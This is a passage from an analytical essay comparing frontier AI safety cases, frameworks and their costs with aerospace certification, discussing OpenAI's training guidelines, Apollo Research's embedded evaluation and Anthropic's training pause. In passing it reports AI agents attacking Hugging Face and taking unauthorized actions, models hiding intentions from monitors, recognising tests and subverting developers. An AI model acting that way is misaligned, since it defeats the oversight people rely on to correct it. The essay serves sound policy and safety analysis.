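OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 extend the idea to training. They require documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star".

The fullest account of the required evidence comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation has to cover three parts of a training run.

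| Part | What the developer should show |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | People and AI agents have reviewed the training data and repaired tasks that a model could pass by cheating; staff track whether models recognise tests |
| Containment | The sandbox and the systems beneath it have several layers of protection, and teams keep attacking them to find gaps; nobody can alter the records of what agents did |
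| Monitoring | Monitors catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and urgent alerts have a time limit for a response |

The Indian Express adds that the automatic graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. The attacks on the sandbox should use versions of the model from the training run and extend to any service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of the internet.

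Once the documentation is complete, another member of the team writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The people running the training have to respond to it. Senior leaders, who each have a veto, then review the case. The leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews. Auditors should get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

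The dissent report is the guidelines' best answer to Greenblatt's objection, since it requires someone to argue the other side. It might have helped with the Nimrod, where nobody was assigned to do this and the independent adviser didn't do its job. But the dissenter works on the same team and presumably depends on the same managers for promotion. An outsider, or at least someone from another department, would find it easier to be blunt.

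The guidelines also call for staff to immediately start a plan to pause every affected run if they discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, researchers should repeat parts of the training with changes to find out what caused the misbehaviour, and the company should publish its findings.

### How far this meets the criticism

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet Feakins and colleagues' call for a through-life safety case. They include questions about datasets, graders and training tasks, to be answered while staff can still change them, and they link those choices to a decision about whether to continue training.

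But they cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out internal and external deployment and the decision whether to filter weapons data out of pre-training. OpenAI has since described a safety review before each new stage, which fills part of the gap. Separate reviews could still miss risks that build up across stages, unless someone maintains a single argument that connects the reviews.

The published accounts of the guidelines don't specify how safe a training run has to be, so Bloomfield and Rushby's second question remains open. A dissenter might put the chance of an escape at 1 in 50 while the training team puts it at 1 in 5,000, but without a stated limit, no one could use either figure to decide whether the run is safe enough.

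thezvi welcomes the guidelines as a good list of aspirations, miles ahead of current practice if OpenAI carries them out fully. He doubts, however, that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems, and worries about relying on a list of risks at all. A capable model might find a route that nobody listed, as the Nimrod's case missed the hazard that mattered. He would also count an attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Aviation treats near misses in much the same way, and a developer that recorded only successful escapes would throw away most of its evidence about the model's intentions.

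In September, OpenAI described safety cases as something to build towards, but on 18 November it listed them among the processes it had already "introduced". It may have made quick progress, or it may now be using the term for documentation that it had earlier hoped would develop into safety cases. It doesn't appear to have published a safety case that would show which.

Outside assessors will see more. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November, partly to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company, examining four claims:

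- training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and red teaming don't bring out subversion;
- models haven't attempted it while staff were using them;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could form the top level of a safety case, and together cover training, testing and use. They aren't equally important, because the third depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence that it hadn't made any.

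Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The redactions can include the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo may explain how they affect a reader's ability to judge that conclusion. Readers could therefore learn whether Apollo believes the fourth claim without being able to check its evidence.

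## What aerospace-grade assurance costs

Apollo Research's six assessors will work a total of roughly 4,000 hours during their four months at OpenAI. The acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told senators in 2019 that the agency had spent about 110,000 hours certifying the 737 MAX. Even so, some FAA officials didn't know how MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, had changed.

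Few aerospace organisations publish their assurance costs, partly because they can't easily separate them from design costs. The published figures vary in age and quality.

### What aerospace pays

The best-known figures are for the space shuttle's flight software. Charles Fishman reported in Fast Company in 1996 that 260 people maintained its 420,000 lines of code on a budget of $35 million a year, or roughly $70 million in today's money. The last three versions had one known error each, and the last 11 had 17 in total. Fishman gave a figure of 5,000 for comparable commercial software. His numbers came from a team proud of its record, and they include only errors that people found.

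Much of the effort went into deciding exactly what the software should do. An upgrade that let the shuttle navigate by satellite changed 6,366 lines, about 1.5% of the program, and the specification for that change was 2,500 pages long.

NASA also funds a separate group in West Virginia that checks the software of its most critical missions. In budget requests from around 2020, NASA put the cost of this independent verification and validation at about $39 million a year, less than 0.2% of the agency's budget. That figure excludes the testing that each project funds itself.

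The added cost of DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, is much less certain. Most estimates come from consultancies that sell certification services, and they range from about a quarter extra to more than double. No independent study seems to have measured the cost of each level. Judging by the number of objectives, the largest cost increase seems to be from Level D to Level C, but that count understates the cost of Level A, whose coverage tests can be very slow. James Jones and Mary Jean Harrold reported in 2003 that one company took seven weeks to run such tests on a program of about 20,000 lines.

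The FAA says it takes five to nine years to certify a new type of airliner. The 737 MAX, a new version of an old design, took five years. The agency spent about 200,000 hours on the Boeing 787, an entirely new design that it certified in 2011. That figure excludes Boeing's own work, which was far larger.

### What AI developers report

OpenAI has published the most specific figure. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model) that it monitors. *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't monitor all its internal inference this way. If a developer monitored half of its inference, its total inference compute would rise by 10%. eWeek therefore overstated the figure by treating it as a fifth of an entire computing cluster. OpenAI also said that its new security standards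 had caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, but gave no amount.

Anthropic has mostly reported how much staff and time its assurance work took, rather than how much money. It paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. They were just under 3% of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

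Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff, mainly from its training and inference teams, had since moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. The company also put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued.

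Figures for safety's share of the budget are scarce. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research done by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on people.

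A single week may not be typical either. Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

### Whether the money exists

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to compare with these costs because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives its results to the end of September, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* covers the first half of the year. For 2025, Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives revenue, Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives compute spending, and The Indian Express gives the operating loss and year-end cash. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model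 over safety concerns* gives the proceeds of the share sale.

| Anthropic | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $33.24 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | About $18.8 billion (calculated) |
| Operating loss | About $8.1 billion | About $1.3 billion (calculated) |
| Cash and short-term investments | $20.3 billion at year end | $131.7 billion on 30 June |
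| Proceeds of the share sale | | $81 billion in November |
| Purchase and lease commitments | | $895.4 billion |

American prospectuses must include audited full-year accounts, but interim results are usually unaudited, so the 2026 column probably is too. The compute figure is calculated from a reported increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%. The company's reported net loss for the nine months was much larger, about $104 billion, but most of it came from accounting charges on notes whose value rose with the company's.

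A rough estimate can show whether Anthropic could pay for far more checking. In the third quarter it took in $16.96 billion and spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, which is about $68 billion and $40 billion a year. Suppose that it did the following:

| Addition | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% on top of all compute, not only the monitored part | $8 billion |
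| Evaluations, attacks on safeguards and repeated training runs | Another 10% of compute | $4 billion |
| Assurance staff | 1,500 people at $1 million each | $1.5 billion |
| Outside examiners | The FAA's 200,000 hours for each of eight releases, at $500 an hour | $0.8 billion |

The total is about $14.3 billion a year, or 21% of revenue. That is roughly $3.6 billion a quarter, less than the $5.4 billion increase in Anthropic's revenue from the second quarter to the third. The company could pay this for several years, but its third-quarter operating loss would have been about $4.1 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

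Most of the estimated cost is compute, so the total depends heavily on the first row. If monitoring covered only half of Anthropic's compute, the total would fall to about $10 billion. Compute may be hard to buy at short notice, and a developer that couldn't get 30% more would have to take it from training or paying customers. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* emphasises how little of that the company has spent, but its cash has to be weighed against $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

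By comparison, the shuttle software team's annual budget, in today's money, equals about nine hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

### Whether a developer can wait

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model had typically changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 37 times during the five years it took to certify the 737 MAX. A six-week delay would take away most of the time a developer typically leads.

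WPXI reported that Dario Amodei called Anthropic's delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to the company's draft prospectus, new releases drive usage and revenue, and staying competitive requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them.

But falling behind for a while doesn't seem to be ruinous. thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because customers disliked some of its models. Its revenue still grew 47% that quarter, though it had more than doubled the quarter before. A developer without Anthropic's existing customers might have fared worse.

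The same growth rate gives a rough price for a delay. If waiting six weeks pushed all of Anthropic's growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be lower by

1 − 1.47^(−6/13) ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

Applying that to the third quarter gives about $2.7 billion, not far below the quarterly cost of all the checking estimated above. This figure is probably too high, because sales of existing models keep growing during a delay, and growth this fast can't last. But it suggests that delay costs as much as compute or staff, although that cost won't appear in any company's accounts.

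After OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August, Heath thought that such a move by a listed company would have provoked a strong market reaction. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors accept such delays, especially since Amodei's essay also said that Claude was helping the company replace outside software, and shares in several software firms fell.

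The effect of a delay also depends on when it occurs. If each model spends six extra weeks in checks while its successor is already in training, the developer can release models as often as before, only six weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. That would slow the cycle itself, because every generation that relied on its predecessor would be delayed again. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. Even 60 days is longer than the seven weeks for which a model typically leads.

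Aircraft makers can bear long certification because their products sell for decades and their competitors must go through the same process. Anthropic's competitors didn't have to wait when Anthropic did. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### What money can't buy yet

The $14.3 billion estimate covers the cost of activities, none of which guarantees a particular level of safety. NASA knew what it was getting for its $35 million because engineers could check each line of shuttle code against a specification. An AI developer could also hire 260 people, but it would have no specification for a frontier model's abilities to give them.

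Developers can already pay for some kinds of assurance, including security fixes, isolated clusters, more monitoring, outside examiners and carefully checked conventional software around a model. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Security engineers know how to do this work, which is probably why Anthropic could reassign product engineers to it and set criteria for finishing it.

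No amount of spending can currently demonstrate that a general-purpose model will almost never cause a catastrophe. More test runs add little if the model detects that they are tests, and aviation regulators have no accepted way to certify machine-learned software for the most critical aircraft functions. Anthropic's prospectus called a model's potential to detect testing a "significant limitation" on judging safety, and said the returns on the company's safety investments are unclear.

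Spending in this area pays for research, which may fail or may not finish before the next release. Tripling the 6% share of compute might speed it up, but according to the prospectus, safety and model development also compete for skilled researchers, and doubling a budget doesn't double their number. A developer could therefore spend as much on assurance as an aircraft maker does and still have to choose between releasing a model with weak evidence of its safety and restricting what the model may do.

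### Who pays in aerospace

NASA and the Pentagon have bought much of their hardest engineering on cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses a contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. A contractor that wants another month of tests can usually charge the government for it. NASA bought the shuttle's software this way. But these contracts give the contractor little reason to economise.

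Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor carries the risk of cost overruns. Boeing agreed in 2014 to develop its Starliner crew capsule for a set sum, and by early 2025 delays and technical faults had cost the company about $2 billion beyond that sum.

Makers of civil aircraft pay most of the cost of assurance because they can't sell an airliner without a certificate. They recover it from airlines, which recover it from passengers. European applicants also pay fees for the regulator's time, while public funds paid for most of the 110,000 hours the FAA spent on the 737 MAX.

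The certificate also makes failure expensive. Boeing couldn't deliver the MAX while it was grounded, and in January 2020 the company estimated the total cost at more than $18 billion. Even extensive extra checking of MCAS would have cost far less.

An AI developer's customers don't reimburse it for checks, and eWeek reported that OpenAI has said it won't pass its monitoring costs directly on to customers. In most places, a developer can sell a model without anyone's approval. It therefore pays for its own checks, while a competitor that spends less on them can charge less or release sooner.

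### Putting rivals under the same bill

Mandatory rules would put AI developers in the position closest to an aircraft maker's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Besides the waiting period, he proposes compulsory risk assessments before training and internal use, outside testing, and giving the authorities power to block a model that falls short of the safety standard for its abilities. That power would work like certification, since a company that skimped on assurance could lose its sales.

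After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but wouldn't slow down alone. A month later the company delayed alone, though only by weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its figures, including the share of compute used for safety, would probably shift if developers coordinated on pace. This implies that competition holds down at least some of Anthropic's safety spending.

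Liability makes developers pay for harm after it occurs, which gives them a reason to spend money on preventing it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that American courts can find a company negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution even if its whole industry omits it. In a 1932 case, a court found tugboat operators in breach for having no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A court could similarly ask whether preventing a cyberattack justified paying for 20% more compute for monitoring.

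That comparison works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it has. American nuclear law deals with this by capping an operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry, which secures quick compensation but leaves any larger loss with the victims. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap, tied to federal certification, could encourage AI developers to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Certification would have to be demanding, or it would remove liability without improving safety much. Amodei would keep existing civil liability, so a company that complied with every AI rule could still owe damages if it failed to take due care.

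Liability can also drive producers out of a market. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It started again after Congress limited claims over older aircraft in 1994.

Shared standards, which OpenAI called for in November, would equalise costs without a new law, but only among the companies that follow them. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer that didn't follow them would save the whole $14.3 billion a year and could spend it on a larger model.

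### Whether assurance protects incumbents

Large companies bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. At 200,000 hours and $500 an hour, an outside examination of one release would cost $100 million. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, has a broader complaint about Amodei's proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules for frontier developers favor companies that can afford large legal teams, and that these companies would then help write the rules and keep competitors out. Other critics have said that tighter regulation could restrict competition, Asianet Newsable reported. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, which gives these critics some support. Certification is only part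 of the reason, though, because developing an airliner costs billions before anyone applies for a certificate.

Frontier AI already has a similar barrier. A newcomer would have to match competitors such as Anthropic, which spent about $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in nine months, so a few hundred million dollars in examination fees would rarely stop it. Monitoring costs also rise with the amount of compute monitored, so they burden a small developer less than a fixed fee would.

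The objection is stronger for a company approaching the frontier with a cheaper method, and for developers of open models, who can't monitor what other people run on their own machines. Amodei would limit his rules to companies at or near the frontier, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies its stricter requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold based on revenue alone would miss a small company with a very dangerous model. Regulators could instead base the rules on a model's capability and the fees on its developer's revenue, or examine small developers at public expense, as the FAA largely does for American aircraft makers of any size.

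## Do the frameworks borrow words without substance

Many critics of frontier safety frameworks make some version of one charge: AI developers have copied the vocabulary of safety engineering and left behind what made it work. As an argument, the charge has four steps:

1. Aerospace practices prevent accidents because engineers understand the physics, learn from past failures, can stop the work and have money for checking.
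2. Frontier AI developers lack much of this.
3. The same practices therefore protect people less when AI developers use them.
4. The familiar names lead people to expect the original protection, which makes them overconfident.

Someone who accepts the first three could still reject the fourth, if the names don't actually fool anyone.

### How well aerospace engineers know their machines

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't work on those projects and doesn't claim to be an expert. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how his colleagues worked. They knew exactly what a device had to do, such as report a measurement every few milliseconds with noise within a set limit, and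 what heat, vibration and radiation it would face. Their models predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They designed tests to produce large amounts of data instead of just a pass or fail, because a reading that differs from the model's prediction reveals something the model left out.

Byrnes argues that nobody can yet write a specification for artificial general intelligence, because much of its value would come from doing things that nobody had specified. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, he couldn't have specified a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AI system that could build a company like Amazon would also face tasks that its developers can't now imagine.

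Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" a very dumb mistake. He wanted hundreds of pages of specifications with acceptable error rates. Byrnes replied that a capable system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. He added that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, the only rule they would need is not to do bad things.

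A commenter suggested aiming lower, such as making a model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. He still considers aerospace practices the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but he complains that nobody knows how to apply them to such an AI system.

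Byrnes is describing good teams, but aerospace organisations have often known less than they claimed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, collected estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. The programme lost two in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million.

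Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Around 2011, NASA reassessed the shuttle's history and put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 per flight for the early missions, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. The early record alone couldn't have settled whether the risk was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and the chance of at most one loss in 25 flights is about 27% if the risk is 1 in 10 per flight and about 97% if it is 1 in 100.

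Feynman also caught NASA using an engineering term without its substance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a booster's O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had never meant the rings to erode, and nobody could predict how deep the next erosion would be. Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor for a bridge because a crack had gone only a third of the way through a beam.

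Aerospace practices didn't always rest on sound knowledge, which weakens the first step of the charge but does little to defend the AI frameworks. The boosters went through the same reviews as the rest of the shuttle, and they failed where NASA's understanding was poor. In both aerospace and AI, a practice seems to protect people only where the knowledge behind it is sound.

### What developers have committed to

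*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed check of the frameworks. It scores twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives a reason for each of the 780 scores. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that a company "may consider" something.

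The weighted totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The lowest scores included:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine developers scored 0% on looking for dangers outside the categories they already track, and none scored above 10%.
- **Tolerable risk.** No developer stated the most risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.
- **Safeguards.** None scored above 10% on setting measurable targets, such as the share of attacks that may get past a filter.
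- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against it was 6%.
- **Outside findings.** All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report.

The developers did much better on go/no-go decisions, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to proceed. They have therefore adopted the decision procedure more fully than the measurements that should inform it. Amazon also scored 74% for protecting its models' weights, which it covered in nearly three pages that named specific encryption standards.

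The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise in their frameworks, so a developer with good private practices could score badly. A developer could also score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. Some companies don't keep their promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

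In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published newer grades. Its expert panel based them on SaferAI's categories and on evidence up to 3 June.

| Developer | SaferAI's score, December 2025 | Panel's grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two scales aren't comparable, but the order is nearly the same. The panel also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system appears to have begun eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. The grades came before OpenAI's training guidelines and the pledges to embed evaluators, so a panel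 grading in December might have given somewhat higher grades.

The evidence supports about half of the second step of the charge. The previous section showed that a company such as Anthropic has the money, and developers have stopped important work several times this year. They mostly lack stated limits on risk and a tested way to show that a model stays within them.

### What the frameworks leave out

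In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that this gap is dangerous. They quote sentences from the frameworks and add the words they think are missing. They add "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for its current models, and "we assess to" where Google DeepMind referred to models that pose severe risks. The added words matter because tests can miss a model's abilities.

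Their main objection is that developers list risks instead of estimating the total. Suppose that a company has reduced the risk from every danger on its list to 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 5% chance that it has missed a danger, and a missed danger would carry a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, that adds

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000,

which is five times the risk from the whole list. (These figures are invented.) Any estimate of the missed dangers would be rough, but leaving them out treats them as zero.

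In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that none of the threats it left unevaluated posed substantial risk. But it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small. They prefer the petroleum industry's approach, in which investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into documented ones, each with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it.

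They also want developers to publish probabilities, even if these are guesses. A number can mislead people, as the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 presumably did. But Feynman could test that figure with simple arithmetic, which he couldn't have done if the managers had only called the risk acceptably low.

The essay covers five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, all of which developers have since revised. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework that treats any foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage as systemic. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay's central objection still stands, because these definitions set how bad an outcome must be to qualify, but not how likely a company may allow it to become.

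### Whom the words mislead

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning replacing established safety methods and terms with poorly defined ones. They argue that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems set limits that society came to accept, whereas AI companies choose their own limits and justify looser ones by pointing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks.

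Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military use, where a developer's weaker meaning of "safe" could displace the standards that weapons have to meet. That concern has become more pressing because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. A defense official could also misread OpenAI's term "High", which means something different in MIL-STD-882.

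Khlaaf and Myers West regard talk of extinction as a distraction that helps companies lower their standards, while Collman and colleagues at MIRI expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence. Both groups complain that developers decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable, so the complaint doesn't depend on either view of extinction risk.

The claim about false confidence has the least evidence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) warns that a framework based on weak evidence can create a "false sense of security", but nobody seems to have tested whether engineering terms make readers trust a policy more. Specialists don't appear to be fooled, since the Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company an overall grade above C+.

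Lawmakers, customers and a company's own managers have less time to check what a term means. People who had worked with engineers for years were persuaded by NASA's "safety factor of three", which suggests that working near experts doesn't offer much protection against misleading terms.

California's Senate Bill 53 makes frameworks legally enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1 million every eight minutes. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise only to "consider" a pause.

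### Aviation began without a record

The best defence of the frameworks is aviation's own history. Early aircraft makers had no long record of failures to learn from, and regulators wrote rules before such a record existed. A critic in the early 1950s could have made much the same charge against jet makers.

In 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to enter passenger service. Its makers had tested a section of the cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people, and the first of them had made only about 1,290 pressurised flights. Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal tore from fatigue. They found that the earlier test had overstated the cabin's resistance to fatigue because the makers had first loaded the test section far beyond normal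 pressure, which made the metal around its weak points more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft they sold.

De Havilland's fatigue test was demanding and done in good faith, but its result was wrong. Engineers kept using fatigue tests and improved them, which made later airliners safer. AI developers could reasonably say that they are at the same stage, and that waiting for a mature science before using any safety practice would leave people less protected.

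Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI may not allow this kind of learning. Some harms could be global or irreversible, abilities can grow quickly and unpredictably, and a model might conceal what it can do. The Comet's water tank tests didn't have this last problem, because an aircraft can't recognise a test and behave better during it.

Most AI incidents have been survivable, including the breach of Hugging Face, and developers have changed their practices in response. The comparison with aviation therefore depends on whether developers reliably turn incidents into better rules. In the December 2025 scoring, ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on having a way to add newly discovered risks to their analysis. Meta scored highest, with 75%. Developers that appeal to aviation's history need this practice, and it is easy to adopt.

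### What partial practices have achieved

Even an unvalidated threshold can change what a company does. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below one of its thresholds, so it treated the model as if it were above it. Claude Opus 4 was the first model the company released with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025).

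Written commitments also let outsiders see a company retreat. The changes they have caught include these:

- Anthropic's original policy included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that the company had removed it, and they had found no similar promise in the other frameworks.
- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by an example, AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace. Stelling and colleagues found that it later replaced this with acceleration compared with "historical rates".
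- xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

A company with a vague policy avoids this kind of embarrassment because it has nothing specific to withdraw. Companies that publish frameworks can therefore benefit from keeping them vague, unless regulators or customers insist on detail. Even so, outsiders learned more from these three broken or diluted commitments than they would have from no commitments at all.

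Developers can also reply that they admit the gaps. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and attaches no explicit limit on risk to them. Anthropic said that it had left persuasion out, and OpenAI described a full safety case for training as a goal. These admissions are a fair answer to an accusation of deceit, but they don't make the safeguards stronger, and people who see only "safety case" in a headline will miss the qualifications.

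Some of the rules have delayed work and forced companies to reveal what they were doing, so the claim that the frameworks have no substance is wrong. The replies do not refute the narrower claim that an AI practice usually protects people less than its aerospace name suggests.

### Controlling the whole organisation

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead treats safety as a matter of controlling a whole system, including its managers and regulators, not of making its parts reliable. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999, probably because its software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Neither the software nor the sensors that registered the jolt had broken, but the engineers had failed to specify that the software should ignore it.

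Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a model's good performance is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety, and that developers should assume the model will fail and show how they would prevent harm when it does. He notes that congressional investigators traced the 737 MAX crashes partly to competition with Airbus, concealment inside Boeing and the company's influence over its own oversight.

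On this view, AI developers borrowed the wrong parts. They took thresholds and evaluations, which concern the model, but paid less attention to how information and orders move through the company. Low governance scores support this. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%.

In Leveson's method of hazard analysis, analysts start from the orders that keep a system safe and work out how each could go wrong. The table applies this method to an order to stop an AI agent. Its second and fourth examples are invented.

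| How the order could fail | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face until a week after the attack |
| Someone gives it when stopping is harmful | An agent halts halfway through moving a hospital's patient records |
| It comes too late | In September, staff took about two and a half hours to stop a training run |
| It ends too soon | Staff lift the order before they have found every copy of the agent |

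This analysis is one of the more practical methods to borrow because developers can do it without knowing the probability of a catastrophe or how a model's weights produce its behaviour. Dobbe also wants developers to rely less on probabilities, and here he disagrees with MIRI's authors. A developer could partly satisfy both by estimating the risk and then planning as though the estimate were wrong.

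However, control depends on feedback, such as the altimeter reading that lets a pilot correct a dive. Leveson's approach would probably have helped with September's delay, when staff had an alert but were unsure what to do with it. It would help much less with a model that hid its plans, because its monitors would have no feedback to act on.

### What money and law can't supply

SaferAI's scores offer a rough way to separate the gaps that developers could close now from those that need new science. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion, which shows how far a company could get by copying its peers. The last column is calculated from their results. (The paper's summary gives a lower combined score of 28% for measuring and judging risk.)

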